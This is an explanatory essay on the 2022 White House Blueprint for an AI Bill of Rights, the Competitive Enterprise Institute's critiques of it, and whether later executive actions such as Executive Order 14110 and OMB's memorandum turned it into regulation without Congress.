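# The Competitive Enterprise Institute's Critique of the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

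## What was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and who is the Competitive Enterprise Institute?

The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* is a 73-page white paper on how governments and companies should design and use automated systems that affect people's lives. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the President and has no regulatory power, released it on October 4, 2022, under President Biden. The paper sets out five principles, includes a long technical companion, and says it is not binding. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a Washington group that advocates free markets and limited government, nevertheless came to see it as an early step towards federal control of AI. Whether a non-binding document can be such a step depends on its contents and on what the rest of the government can do with it.

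### From magazine article to white paper

The idea became public a year earlier, when Eric Lander directed OSTP and Alondra Nelson was his deputy for science and society. In their *Wired* article *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World*, Lander and Nelson (2021) recalled that Americans had adopted the original Bill of Rights to guard against the powerful government they had just created, and argued that they now needed one to guard against powerful technologies. They suggested including a right to know when AI influences a decision about one's civil rights, freedom from AI that nobody has carefully audited, freedom from pervasive surveillance, and recourse for people whom an algorithm harms. To enforce these rights, they wrote, the federal government could refuse to buy products that fell short, require its contractors to comply, or adopt new laws and regulations.

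Arnold & Porter's *The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) highlights the passage on enforcement and suggests that the administration may have settled for a white paper because legislation would be hard to get through Congress.

OSTP spent the year in between consulting. It co-hosted six panel discussions with groups such as the Center for American Progress and the Mozilla Foundation, held two listening sessions that drew more than 300 people, and met with civil rights organizations and companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. Its one formal request for information received 130 responses. The request covered biometrics, technologies that identify people or infer things about them from their face, voice or movements. OSTP also consulted within the government. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who advised OSTP from May 2021 to August 2022, told Hendrix (2022), in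 *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, that it took time to make sure everyone in government was comfortable with the text.

### The five principles

The Blueprint says people should be protected from unsafe or ineffective systems. Systems should be tested before release and monitored afterwards, and not deploying them should be a real option. People should not face algorithmic discrimination. They should have a say over data about them, and developers should collect only what the specific context strictly requires. People should know when an automated system is in use and why it reached an outcome that affects them (notice and explanation). Where appropriate, they should be able to opt out and reach a person who can fix problems (human alternatives).

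Stated this generally, the principles are hard to disagree with. OSTP made more concrete demands in the technical companion, which explains why each principle matters, what people should expect of a system, and where similar practices already exist.

By algorithmic discrimination, OSTP meant that an automated system helps to cause "unjustified different treatment or impacts" that put people at a disadvantage on grounds such as race, sex, religion, age or disability. Because the definition covers impacts as well as treatment, a system that never uses race as an input can still discriminate. The definition is also broader than the law. OSTP wrote that such discrimination "may" be illegal, depending on the circumstances, and the companion's expectations are meant to cover cases where no legal protection is clearly established.

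The main tool here is disparity testing. A developer first looks for proxies, data that correlate closely with a demographic trait, and removes them or limits their weight. The developer then compares the system's results across groups, both before release and in use. OSTP listed several measures, including how well the system performs for each group, whether groups fare alike, and calibration, which is whether a given score means the same thing regardless of who receives it. If a gap appears, whoever runs the system should document it and justify any continued use. The developer should also try several models and choose the one with the least adverse impact. If nothing closes the gap adequately, the organization should reconsider using the system at all. OSTP did not set a numerical threshold for an unacceptable gap.

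In one of the companion's examples of what such a test can find, a widely used health care algorithm predicted patients' future needs from the past cost of their care. Black patients generally had less access to care, so their costs were lower than those of equally ill white patients, and the algorithm scored them as having less need. The researchers who found this bias showed that they could reduce it by predicting something else, such as active chronic conditions.

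The notice and explanation principle also combines familiar requirements with demanding ones. Under it, users should learn about an automated system before or while it affects them, and the notice should name both the organization that designed each component and the one that uses it. An explanation should come with the decision or soon after. OSTP's motivating example was an older client with disabilities who lost home care paid for by Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. Her lawyer could not find out why until a witness in court mentioned that the state had adopted a new algorithm. Federal credit law already requires lenders to give consumers similar explanations. But the companion goes further for high-stakes settings such as criminal justice, where it calls for "only fully transparent models", whose behavior a developer can explain in full beforehand.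 That would rule out many machine-learning systems, whose developers can at best interpret a decision after it is made.

The right to opt out in favor of a human alternative applies only "where appropriate", which depends on reasonable expectations in the context. The human alternative should be prompt and not unreasonably burdensome. People should also have a human fallback when a system fails, makes an error, or produces a result they want to contest. The reviewer's decision has to take effect throughout the system, and staff need training against automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. In sensitive fields, no system should intervene directly in a high-risk matter, such as a criminal sentence or medical care, without human consideration. OSTP cited call centers, where customers can dial zero for an operator, as a precedent. It also described a failure in Colorado, where applicants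 for unemployment benefits needed a smartphone to prove their identity and had no readily available human alternative.

### What it covered, and whom it spared

The Blueprint applies to any automated system, whether its operator is public or private, that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities, or access to critical resources and services. It covers more than AI, because it defines an automated system as anything that "uses computation as whole or part of a system" to reach outcomes, aid decisions, collect data or otherwise interact with people. It excludes only passive infrastructure such as web hosting and data storage. OSTP's examples include hiring software, credit scoring, tenant screening, content moderation and controls for the electrical grid. A spreadsheet that a landlord uses to rank applicants would seem to qualify too. Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that the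 breadth was deliberate, since what people call AI can change from one month to the next.

The Blueprint applied less strictly to police and security agencies. OSTP accepted that notice may be inappropriate where it would expose law enforcement sources or methods. It left national security and defense to existing policies, such as the Defense Department's AI principles, which the Blueprint could inform "where feasible". The principles were also not to limit any lawful activity of a government agency. Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, complained in Lawfare's *The AI Bill of Rights Makes Uneven Progress on Algorithmic Protections* that the non-binding principles were "especially nonbinding to law enforcement".

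### Legal status

In the Blueprint's disclaimer, OSTP called the document "non-binding" and said it "does not constitute U.S. government policy". The Blueprint does not change any statute or regulation, or direct how one should be interpreted. Nobody can use it as grounds to sue the government, and a company that followed every principle could still be breaking existing law.

Elsewhere OSTP was more ambitious. It wrote that where existing law or policy gives no guidance, the Blueprint "should be used to inform policy decisions", and that some of its protections would need new laws or policies. The Blueprint could be optional and still be meant to guide policy, but OSTP's statements leave open which officials would act on it and how. The American government has several instruments for putting such advice into effect, and they differ in whom they bind.

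| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, normally with the President's signature | Everyone it covers, public or private | The Fair Credit Reporting Act: anyone who denies credit because of a credit report must notify the consumer |
| Regulation | An agency, under a power that a statute gives it | The people and firms within that power | The risk-based pricing rule under the same act: lenders must disclose a borrower's credit score or say when a credit report has led to worse terms |
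| Executive order | The President | Federal agencies; private firms only indirectly, for instance through contracts, unless a statute gives the President more power | Executive Order 13960 of December 2020: nine principles for certain agencies' own use of AI |
| OMB memorandum | The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House | Federal agencies | A late-2020 instruction to agencies to report what authority they have to regulate AI |
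| Guidance document | Usually the agency that enforces the law in question | Nobody outside government by its own force | Advice of May 2022 from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission on hiring software and disability law |

The Blueprint belongs in the last row, where Arnold & Porter also put it, but it is a weak example. When the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission publishes guidance, employers know that the commission can pursue them for breaking the underlying law, whereas OSTP does not enforce any laws.

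Binding instruments are not always effective either. Engler wrote in Lawfare that many departments, including Justice and Labor, did not respond to OMB's instruction, and that the Environmental Protection Agency reported no relevant authority even though it had regulated air quality models since 1978.

### The agency actions

The White House issued a *Fact Sheet* (2022) on the same day as the Blueprint, listing actions across the government that would "advance the Blueprint". A few were, or might become, regulations. The Department of Health and Human Services had proposed a rule against discrimination by algorithms in clinical decisions, the Federal Trade Commission was exploring rules on commercial surveillance, and mortgage regulators planned to propose quality standards for software that values homes. Others were guidance. The Department of Housing and Urban Development promised guidance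 on tenant screening, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had confirmed that a lender must explain a refusal of credit even if a black-box model produced it. The administration also promised new policies on how agencies buy and use AI, the first lever Lander and Nelson had named.

Not all of these actions resulted from the Blueprint. The employment guidance dated from May 2022, and the health department had already issued its proposal. The only item on the list about the Blueprint itself was a Department of Labor publication on what it meant for workers. Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (2022) reported that officials expected enforcement to proceed sector by sector. On the web page that announced the release, the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), OSTP called the commitments "only a down payment" and the start of a long-term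 change in how the government designs, uses and regulates automated systems.

### First reactions

Critics from business and pro-technology groups mostly argued that existing law was enough. In *White House AI Bill of Rights Is All Wrong*, Daniel Castro (2022) called the Blueprint "an insult to both AI and the Bill of Rights". Castro directed the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favors wider use of AI. He noted that laws against discrimination and unlawful surveillance already apply to digital tools, but he also wanted the administration to press Congress for a federal data protection act.

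In *Trump Green-Lit American AI Innovation. Biden Throws Up Roadblocks*, a statement from NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, Jennifer Huddleston warned that constant testing and review would build "steep barriers to entry" for small firms, though she qualified this with "if put into practice". NetChoice was less careful when it accused the White House of calling for new regulations. It quoted OSTP's remark that some of the protections would require new laws or policies, but on the same page OSTP declined to take a position on any legislative proposal.

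The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) wrote to OSTP's new director with more technical complaints. It found the definition of an automated system far too broad and saw little point in outside audits while no standards for auditing AI existed. It also objected, correctly, that OSTP had sought formal comment only on biometrics, though OSTP lists the Chamber among both those who responded and those it met. Later, in *U.S. Chamber Warns Mandating AI Bill of Rights Undermines Global Competitiveness*, the Chamber protested against agencies implementing the Blueprint as policy when the administration had said it was not policy.

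Industry was divided over the Blueprint. Two software trade associations praised it in the White House's *What They Are Saying* (2022), a collection of favorable responses. The collection also includes Consumer Reports, which wanted Congress to write the recommendations into law. Many others who welcomed the Blueprint also wanted something firmer. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) urged enforcement and regulation across the government, with no exemptions for police or national security. Khari Johnson of *Wired* called the paper "toothless against Big Tech", according to Common Dreams' *AI Bill of Rights* (2022). Engler thought this criticism was misplaced. He wrote in Lawfare that OSTP's work "was never going to have teeth" and that the real work of regulation would fall to the agencies. Brookings' *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's blueprint*, which followed a panel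 that December, concluded that legislation might be the only way to secure the rights.

### The Competitive Enterprise Institute

Fred L. Smith Jr. founded CEI in 1984. It argues for less regulation in fields from energy to finance and technology through research, campaigns and lawsuits, and has long focused on the cost of federal rules. Clyde Wayne Crews, its best-known writer on the subject, publishes *Ten Thousand Commandments*, an annual survey in which he counts the rules agencies issue and estimates what regulation costs the economy. His recent estimates are roughly $2 trillion a year, without subtracting any benefits. Crews also writes about what he calls "regulatory dark matter", the guidance documents, memoranda and notices that he believes agencies use to steer private conduct without the public procedure a regulation normally requires. The Blueprint, a White House paper that disclaimed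 all legal force, was the kind of document he studies.

The other relevant CEI author, James Broughel, is an economist who came from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University. He has written mainly on how regulation affects economic growth and how agencies weigh costs against benefits. OSTP's lists of panelists, respondents and meeting participants do not include CEI, and CEI's earliest known text on the Blueprint dates from July 2023, nine months after the release.

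## What did CEI say was wrong with the Blueprint?

Two CEI writers criticized the Blueprint in 2023. In July, Clyde Wayne Crews objected to the whole idea because he thought the White House had misunderstood whom a bill of rights protects, and from what. In October, James Broughel complained that proposals of this kind contained few concrete policies and almost no evidence about the size of the problems. CEI seems to have published nothing about the Blueprint before July 2023.

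### Crews on the meaning of a bill of rights

Crews brought up the Blueprint in *Careful* (2023), a *Forbes* column that CEI excerpted on its website. The column, published on July 25, attacked an announcement President Biden had made that month, in which he presented "voluntary commitments" on AI from seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and called for legislation. In the first sentence, Crews referred to another of Washington's "periodic 'Bill of Rights' proclamations misconstruing who is protected from what".

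He did not spell out the argument there, but his next points suggest what he meant. He wrote that the first job was to "discipline AI's would-be regulators", because the administrative state (the federal agencies and their rule-making) itself posed the main risk of AI misuse. The constitutional point behind this is that the first ten amendments limit what the government may do to people, such as censoring them or searching their homes without good reason, but do not bind a private employer or a bank. If the White House offers to protect people from companies' software, the government becomes the protector and may want more power for the job. Crews still held this view three years later, when he argued about newer AI plans in *Welcome to the Machine* (Crews, 2026) that "the threat is less that private firms will misbehave than that government will".

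Others had noticed the difficulty before him. When Lander and Nelson first proposed an AI bill of rights, the trade publication Biometric Update, in *Is it time for a bill of rights to keep AI*, called their comparison with the original Bill of Rights "unsettling" because it seemed to assume that AI could grow as powerful as national leaders. In an October statement included in ITIF's *6 Reactions to the White House’s AI Bill of Rights* (2022), Castro noted that the Fourth Amendment already protects Americans from unreasonable government intrusion.

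Lander and Nelson understood this history, though, and also described the original Bill of Rights as a guard against government. The Blueprint's title is a stretch, but American law already includes rights against private parties, mostly through statutes. For example, an employer may not reject an applicant because of her sex, and a lender has to explain why it refused a loan.

The Blueprint also covers the government's own systems, and OSTP criticized several of them. One algorithm repeatedly sent police to neighborhoods they already patrolled, even when crime was higher elsewhere. Airport body scanners flagged transgender travelers for extra screening more often than other travelers. A fraud detector for unemployment insurance raised false alarms, and people lost wages and tax returns without any chance to explain. OSTP included the Privacy Act of 1974 among its models of good practice.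 The act limits the personal records that federal agencies may keep and lets people sue an agency that breaks the rules.

This reply is weaker on enforcement. The original Bill of Rights is meant to let citizens stop the government from doing certain things, but the Blueprint is not binding, so they cannot use it against the government or a company. On this narrower point, Crews had good grounds for saying that the name misleads.

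### Broughel on the lack of detail

Broughel's October 2023 CEI paper, *Rules for Robots*, covers AI regulation in general, from hiring software to the risk of human extinction, and the Blueprint is one of many proposals it discusses. Broughel wrote that the Blueprint and a framework from Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, "provide little detail about specific, concrete policies". Broughel also quoted the headings of the Blueprint's five principles and called them "only slightly more specific" than Microsoft's list of values, which includes "fairness" and "transparency".

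Ten months before CEI's critique, Jonah Cader, a graduate fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, also found the Blueprint too lofty and urged the administration to "move beyond idealistic principles." Unlike CEI's critique, Cader (2022), in *White House AI Bill of Rights risks national security*, proposed a substitute, privacy-preserving machine learning, which is a set of techniques for training models without exposing the underlying data.

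Broughel's remark fairly describes the headings, but it is much less fair to the technical companion, where OSTP was specific about what a careful organization would do. For instance, OSTP said that people testing a system for disparities should keep the demographic data they use separate from the system's own data, and that an organization offering human review should publish its average and maximum waiting times. OSTP also cited existing laws, such as a 2019 Idaho statute that requires pretrial risk assessment tools to be shown to be free of bias before they are used and their records to be open to the public.

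But these are mostly practices, and Broughel was asking about policies. OSTP did not say which companies would have to follow which practice, by when, or what would happen if they refused. It expected later guidance for particular sectors to settle these questions. Broughel also wanted rules to fit particular uses, arguing that a sensible approach to self-driving cars would make no sense for military drones. A document covering every sector probably could not have given him the detail he wanted without becoming the sort of broad regulation he opposed.

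### The four-step test

Broughel spends more of his paper on the complaint about evidence. He found "almost no empirical dimension to many of these discussions" and wrote that the participants mostly failed to address how far the problems exist, "if they exist at all". He was criticizing AI proposals as a group and did not examine the Blueprint's examples. In a CEI blog post about the paper, *It's time to bring reason to emotional AI debates*, he made the broader claim that calls to regulate AI "lack a rational basis grounded in evidence".

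His remedy is a test with four steps, which he wants policymakers to complete before they regulate.

1. Show that a problem exists. Policymakers should identify a market failure, meaning that people's needs go unmet although someone could meet them at an acceptable price, perhaps because buyers lack information. A failure that government itself caused counts too. They need evidence that the problem is severe or systemic, and evidence for their theory of its cause.
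2. Define the desired outcome. The goal should be measurable, and policymakers should choose in advance the data that will track it and the interim results that would tell them to change course.
3. List the alternatives. The list should start with doing nothing, which serves as the baseline. It should also include existing law, self-regulation, voluntary standards and the removal of existing rules. New regulations come after these, with the most flexible first.
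4. Rank the alternatives. Cost-benefit analysis puts both sides in dollars. Cost-effectiveness analysis compares what each option costs per unit of an agreed goal, such as one fraud prevented. Risk-risk analysis weighs the risks a policy reduces against those it increases.

Broughel adapted the test from the procedure federal agencies are supposed to follow when writing regulations. His main sources are Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, and the 2003 version of Circular A-4, in which OMB explains how to prepare a regulatory assessment. He admitted that agencies follow these principles inconsistently, but he wanted to extend them to bills in Congress and proposals from international bodies. He also placed the burden of proof on anyone who wants to regulate AI preemptively.

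It is doubtful that the Blueprint should have to pass this test. It states principles and imposes no rules, so there are no compliance costs to count until an agency or Congress decides who must do what. Any dollar figure for the principle that people should know when a system is being used to judge them would have been guesswork. Still, OSTP meant the Blueprint to inform policy, and Broughel could reasonably answer that officials should find out how big a problem is before they choose principles for solving it.

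OSTP had more evidence for that first step than his paper suggests. It cited a model, used at more than 500 universities to predict which students would drop out, that rated Black students as high risk up to four times as often as otherwise similar white students. It also cited a model for predicting sepsis, installed in hundreds of hospitals, that performed worse than its maker claimed. Problems on that scale are more than anecdotes, but OSTP did not estimate how common such failures are among automated systems as a whole or weigh them against the systems' benefits. Brookings likewise treated the risks of AI as "widely known for quite some time", the kind of assurance Broughel refused to accept. His own paper is no better here, since he listed bias among the risks AI already poses and mentioned recruitment and credit scoring, but cited no study.

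### A hiring tool under the test

OSTP described a hiring tool trained on the records of a company's employees, most of them men. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and rejected women for spurious reasons. Broughel did not discuss this tool, but his four steps can be applied to it, and three of the Blueprint's principles are relevant.

Under the principle on algorithmic discrimination, the company should have compared the tool's results for men and women before using it. Broughel warned against cherry-picking isolated examples, so one faulty tool would not persuade him that federal action was necessary. OSTP also cited advertising systems that showed supermarket cashier jobs overwhelmingly to women. According to NYU Tandon's *AI hiring experts on President Biden’s AI Bill of Rights*, researchers at New York University found that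 a résumé's format or the presence of a LinkedIn address could change the results of software that predicts applicants' personalities. Such unreliability can hurt applicants of any group, and comparing results for men and women might not reveal it. These examples don't establish how often hiring software rejects people it should not.

Broughel and the White House held similar views on the cause of algorithmic bias. Broughel wrote that if a face recognition system misidentifies people of one race more often than others, correcting its mistakes one at a time is like mopping a wet floor under a leaky roof, and the real repair is to train the system on better data. Alondra Nelson had recommended much the same for biased hiring software on the day the Blueprint came out. Nelson (2022), in *Remarks of Dr. Alondra Nelson at the White House Gathering on Technology*, said a company could collect better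 data, redesign the algorithm and rethink its hiring process. The hiring tool needs the two additional steps because its data may have described the company's workforce accurately. That workforce was mostly male, which made it a poor guide to who would do the job well, so training the tool on more records of the same kind would have left the bias in place.

The second step would be harder for OSTP. Suppose the tool recommends 30 of every 100 men and 15 of every 100 women with similar qualifications. A regulator would have to say what gap is acceptable and how soon the company should reach it, and the Blueprint contains no such number. OSTP had collected some of the material for the third step. Its examples include the guidance on how existing disability law applies to hiring software, and an industry initiative's questionnaire for businesses buying software to evaluate workers. Broughel would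 count the first as existing law and the second as private governance. OSTP presented both as good practice without asking whether either would be enough by itself or ranking them by cost or effect.

Broughel's approach is more favorable to the Blueprint's call for notice and explanation. OSTP pointed out that a rejected applicant may not know whether a person turned her down or an algorithm moved her to the bottom of the list. Lack of information is a standard cause of market failure, and Broughel preferred rules that make companies disclose things to rules that dictate how they write their code. He added that disclosure becomes burdensome when it involves intrusive audits or exposes proprietary information. A short notice to applicants would do neither, but the Blueprint's proposals for sensitive fields, including employment, might do both. OSTP wanted developers in those fields to consider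 giving access to source code during lawsuits, under confidentiality orders, and to use models that people can examine directly. The call for such models is also a design standard, and Broughel generally favored standards for how well a system performs over rules about how to build it.

New York City had already made notice a legal requirement in hiring. As Broughel described the law, companies that use AI to hire must tell job seekers in advance and have an independent auditor test the software every year for bias by race, ethnicity and gender. The law took effect on July 5, 2023. It covers people who live in the city, but Broughel thought it could change practices elsewhere, and he worried about a patchwork of local rules. He also thought its costs "could well end up being substantial", but he gave no estimate, so this prediction falls short of the standard of evidence he set for regulators.

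Human alternatives would let the applicant ask for a person to consider her application, where appropriate, and OSTP wanted human consideration before any adverse employment decision. It cited a large corporation whose automated system fired workers with no way to appeal. Broughel included "human alternatives" in his list of the Blueprint's principles and did not argue against them. His leaky roof analogy comes closest to an objection, because a reviewer who reverses one woman's rejection leaves the tool unchanged. But fixing the tool does nothing for the woman who has already lost her interview, and OSTP had also asked organizations to make sure that errors found on review do not recur. Neither Broughel nor OSTP tried to estimate what the reviewers would cost a company that receives thousands of applications, which is the obvious question for his fourth step.

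### Broughel's concessions

Broughel conceded much to the White House. He called many of the values in AI policy documents "broadly agreeable and uncontroversial", such as testing before release and human control of AI systems. In *‘Rules for Robots’ report offers framework for AI regulation*, CEI's press release for his paper, he named discrimination and privacy among the risks of AI. In the paper itself, he put discrimination among the "more substantiated concerns", unlike extinction, though he thought regulators could handle much of it with their existing powers. He accepted that regulation would be necessary where current law is inadequate and market failures are substantial. He also acknowledged that critics of AI proposals "can be light on providing details" themselves.

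These concessions separate Broughel from Crews. Better evidence and a cheaper rule could in principle persuade Broughel, whereas Crews objects to who holds the power, and no study of hiring software would resolve that. They also disagreed about the voluntary commitments in 2023. Crews saw a White House deal with "select elite companies" that would help turn the industry into a cartel. Broughel also warned that large firms try to capture their regulators, but he counted voluntary agreements between industry and government among the "more encouraging steps". He noted, however, that this one left open how the companies would test their systems and what would count as safe or unbiased. The two came closest to agreeing on the state's own use of AI. Broughel suggested that the debate about regulation should perhaps start with government abuse, the area where OSTP had left the most exceptions.

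## Did the Blueprint lead to regulation that Congress had not authorised?

The Blueprint mostly did not lead to unauthorised regulation. President Biden turned several of its principles into binding instructions, but these applied to federal agencies, and Congress had passed laws calling for them. His administration also imposed new duties on AI companies on much weaker legal grounds, but those duties did not come from the Blueprint.

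### The argument and who made it

CEI's writers connected the Blueprint with federal control of AI in a few short remarks, without setting out a full argument. A complete version would need three premises:

1. The Blueprint describes duties for private firms.
2. Later acts of the executive branch put those duties into effect.
3. Congress had not given the executive branch the power to do this.

If all three are true, the Blueprint was a step towards regulation without Congress.

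Crews asserted the middle step, or something close to it. In the July 2023 column that CEI excerpted, he wrote that Biden was "escalating federal power" over AI on top of "numerous directives" and the latest "Bill of Rights". By escalation he meant that month's voluntary commitments and Biden's appeal for legislation. In CEI's *This model AI legislation would regulate government instead of the private sector* (April 2024), he wrote that the federal government was prone to exploiting the phrase "AI Bill of Rights" for "regulatory escapades", but he did not name any.

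Broughel called Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI "the biggest policy mistake of my lifetime" in *Forbes*, according to CEI's *AI Not Science Fiction and Can Wreck Our Lives*, and said it might prove one of the most dangerous government policies in years. In these remarks he addressed the order's likely effects and mentioned neither the Blueprint nor Congress.

The premise about private firms can be drawn from the Blueprint, which sets out what employers, lenders and landlords should do, although "duties" overstates this because OSTP disclaimed any legal force. Neither Crews nor Broughel stated the premise about Congress in these texts, and it does not fit their views very well. Broughel thought regulators could handle much AI discrimination with their existing powers. Crews complained in July 2023 that Biden was asking Congress for a law, and in April 2024 he wrote that "mercifully"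 Congress seemed unlikely to pass one. A new statute would have settled any doubt about authority, but Crews would have disliked it just as much.

### What the executive branch took from the Blueprint

The best evidence that the Blueprint had consequences is *Executive Order 14110* (Biden, 2023), which listed it among the "important steps" on which the administration would build. Biden also told OMB to require safeguards for the government's own use of AI that were "derived from" the Blueprint and from the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The safeguards included notice, checks for algorithmic discrimination, and human consideration of adverse decisions.

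OMB published a draft within days. Its *Request for Comments on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2023) called the Blueprint a voluntary framework and said OMB wanted to "build upon" such work. OMB's director, Shalanda Young, issued the final version on March 28, 2024. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) gave agencies until December 1, 2024 to adopt minimum practices or stop using the AI concerned. The strictest practices applied to "rights-impacting" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's civil rights, opportunities or access to essential services.

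| Blueprint principle | What OMB required for rights-impacting AI |
|---|---|
| Safe and effective systems | An impact assessment, a test under realistic conditions, a review by officials who did not develop the system, and continued monitoring |
| Protection from algorithmic discrimination | A check for significant disparities between demographic groups. An agency that could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination had to stop using the AI for decisions |
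| Data privacy | No separate practice; existing privacy rules continued to apply |
| Notice and explanation | Notice to people likely to feel the AI's effects, and to anyone who received an adverse decision because of it. Explanations only where other rules already demanded them |
| Human alternatives | Human review of contested decisions and a way to opt out, both where practicable |

An agency's chief AI officer could waive a practice that would seriously impede critical operations, and agencies did not have to offer an opt-out from AI that they used solely to investigate crime or detect fraud. Young cited the Blueprint only as one of several sources of additional, optional practices.

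The Center for American Progress (2023), a liberal think tank that had campaigned for an order centered on the Blueprint, told OMB that its draft memorandum put the Blueprint's principles "into effect" for federal use. It also criticized the draft for omitting data privacy and for letting agencies give notice mainly through their public inventories of AI systems, which were often one long PDF or spreadsheet. In the final memorandum, Young required "reasonable and timely notice" where people deal with the system but did not add a privacy practice.

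Until the President gave an order, the Blueprint seems to have achieved little. Three researchers at Virginia Commonwealth University, Lage, Pruitt and Arnold (2024), in *Who Followed the Blueprint?*, searched the public records of 15 federal departments, starting a year after its release. Only five departments had mentioned it by name: Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs. Twelve had done work that matched at least one of its principles. (That count is a little loose, because the researchers name only two exceptions, Interior and Transportation, which would leave thirteen.)

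Much of the agency work that matched the Blueprint had other causes. The health department had published an AI strategy in January 2021, partly in response to President Trump's Executive Order 13960, and NIST had begun its risk framework in July 2021. Treasury appointed an official for responsible AI two months after the Blueprint came out, but under its plan for complying with the same Trump order. Lage and colleagues thought that such orders, along with public concern after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, probably mattered more than the Blueprint.

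Their method could easily miss influence. They interviewed nobody, and officials who followed the Blueprint had no reason to say so on the record. They also left out independent agencies and the private sector, and did not systematically search each department's bureaus. Above all, they studied the Blueprint's first year, before OMB had finished its memorandum. Their finding that OSTP's advice alone influenced few departments is consistent with Biden later making part of it compulsory.

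The U.S. Chamber of Commerce suspected that agencies were already using the Blueprint without saying so publicly. It said it had filed six freedom of information requests and had not received an adequate answer to any of them. It then asked OSTP and the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, about the Blueprint's role in procurement. Procurement was a sensible place to look because rules on what agencies may buy can change the products companies offer.

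### The OMB memorandum and CEI's reply to it

Young wrote that the memorandum "governs only agencies' own use of AI" and created no rights or obligations for the public. She expressly excluded agencies' regulation of other people's AI. Congress had also called for OMB guidance to agencies in two laws, the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 and the earlier AI in Government Act, passed in 2020.

The memorandum could still affect companies that sold AI to the government, because an agency had to test a vendor's product and obtain information about its data. Mondaq's *The Impact of New Requirements and Guidance for AI Governance* (2024), a law-firm article, told employers that the memorandum had no legal effect on the private sector but might be "a sign of things to come". This is roughly CEI's worry, but the article presented it as a prediction.

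CEI did not object to the memorandum on grounds of authority, although it had the opportunity. OMB had invited comments on any part of the draft, and Broughel replied on December 5, 2023. In CEI's *OMB Proposed Memorandum on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2023), he credited the draft with "some proactive steps" towards responsible government use of AI and did not mention the Blueprint. Silence is weak evidence of agreement, but CEI often fights agencies over their powers and would have known how to raise the point.

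Broughel asked for mortality risk analysis, following ten steps from a book chapter he had written with the economist Dustin Chambers. The method is based on the idea that complying with a policy uses money people would otherwise have spent or invested, some of it in ways that keep them alive. An analyst estimates the policy's cost over time, net of any savings, and divides it by the estimated number of lives the policy saves. The analyst then compares the result with the "value of an induced death", the cost that leads to one additional death elsewhere.

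As an invented example, suppose a safeguard costs $500 million and saves two lives, and every $100 million of cost leads to one death. The safeguard then causes five deaths and prevents two. Because the balance can reverse in later years, Broughel also wanted agencies to track it over time.

Broughel's focus on mortality could be useful for software that helps to treat patients or control vehicles. It is much less useful when an algorithm wrongly denies a veteran a benefit, since that harm may never show up as a death. Broughel accepted that other risks exist but argued that few people would deny the importance of mortality. If anything, his proposal would have made the memorandum more demanding.

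### Old statutes and private firms

Agencies that regulate private firms mostly said they needed no new powers. In April 2023 the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a joint statement on bias in automated systems. They said that existing legal authorities apply to such systems "just as they apply to other practices". On this view, an employer that illegally rejects women breaks the same law whether software or a person makes the decision. Lage and colleagues counted the statement as work in line with the Blueprint but found it hard to connect the two.

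Biden also relied on existing law in the order's sections on civil rights and consumers. He told the housing department to issue guidance on how tenant screening could violate laws such as the Fair Housing Act. He also "encouraged" two financial regulators to consider requiring the firms they oversee to check their lending models for bias, where possible. This is probably the closest he came to imposing the Blueprint's disparity testing on private companies, and he left the decision to the regulators, acting under their statutes.

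*Taking Further Agency Action on AI*, a 2024 report by the Center for American Progress and the advocacy group Governing for Impact, examines how much power those statutes gave agencies. It makes more than 80 recommendations for using existing law in fields such as employment, education, housing and finance. The report complicates both sides' arguments. It shows that Congress had already granted considerable power over AI, but also that the Blueprint's supporters wanted agencies to act without waiting for a new law. The two groups acknowledged that they had not assessed how each proposal would fare in court.

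An agency would exceed its authority if it punished a company for a disparity that no statute forbids. The Blueprint makes that mistake more likely because it defines algorithmic discrimination more broadly than the law does. In their joint statement, the four agencies did not claim the power to punish such disparities.

### The charge of overreach

Two witnesses at a House hearing in March 2024 made the argument about Congress's authority directly. In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Neil Chilson (2024) gave his own views rather than those of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, where he was head of AI policy. He counted 136 reports, rules, guidance documents and other tasks in the order, but he mainly criticised section 4.2.

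In that section, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers of the most powerful AI models to give the government their training plans, their security measures and the results of certain safety tests. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with a lower threshold for some biological models. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report to the government.

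Chilson argued that Congress had passed the act to increase production for national defense, but Biden was using it to supervise an industry indefinitely. He added that there was no emergency and that a president may not regulate alone while Congress is considering bills on the same subject. A defender could point out that the act lets the government demand information from industry, but Chilson said officials usually use that provision to find out where the country needs more productive capacity. His objection is serious, and no court settled it while the order was in force.

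Section 4.2 does not help the case against the Blueprint, however, because Biden did not cite the Blueprint there. Both call for testing, but the Blueprint mainly concerns people affected by automated decisions, while section 4.2 mainly concerns dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Chilson also said the order was "on its strongest legal and policy grounds" when it dealt with the government's own use of AI, which is the part Biden derived from the Blueprint.

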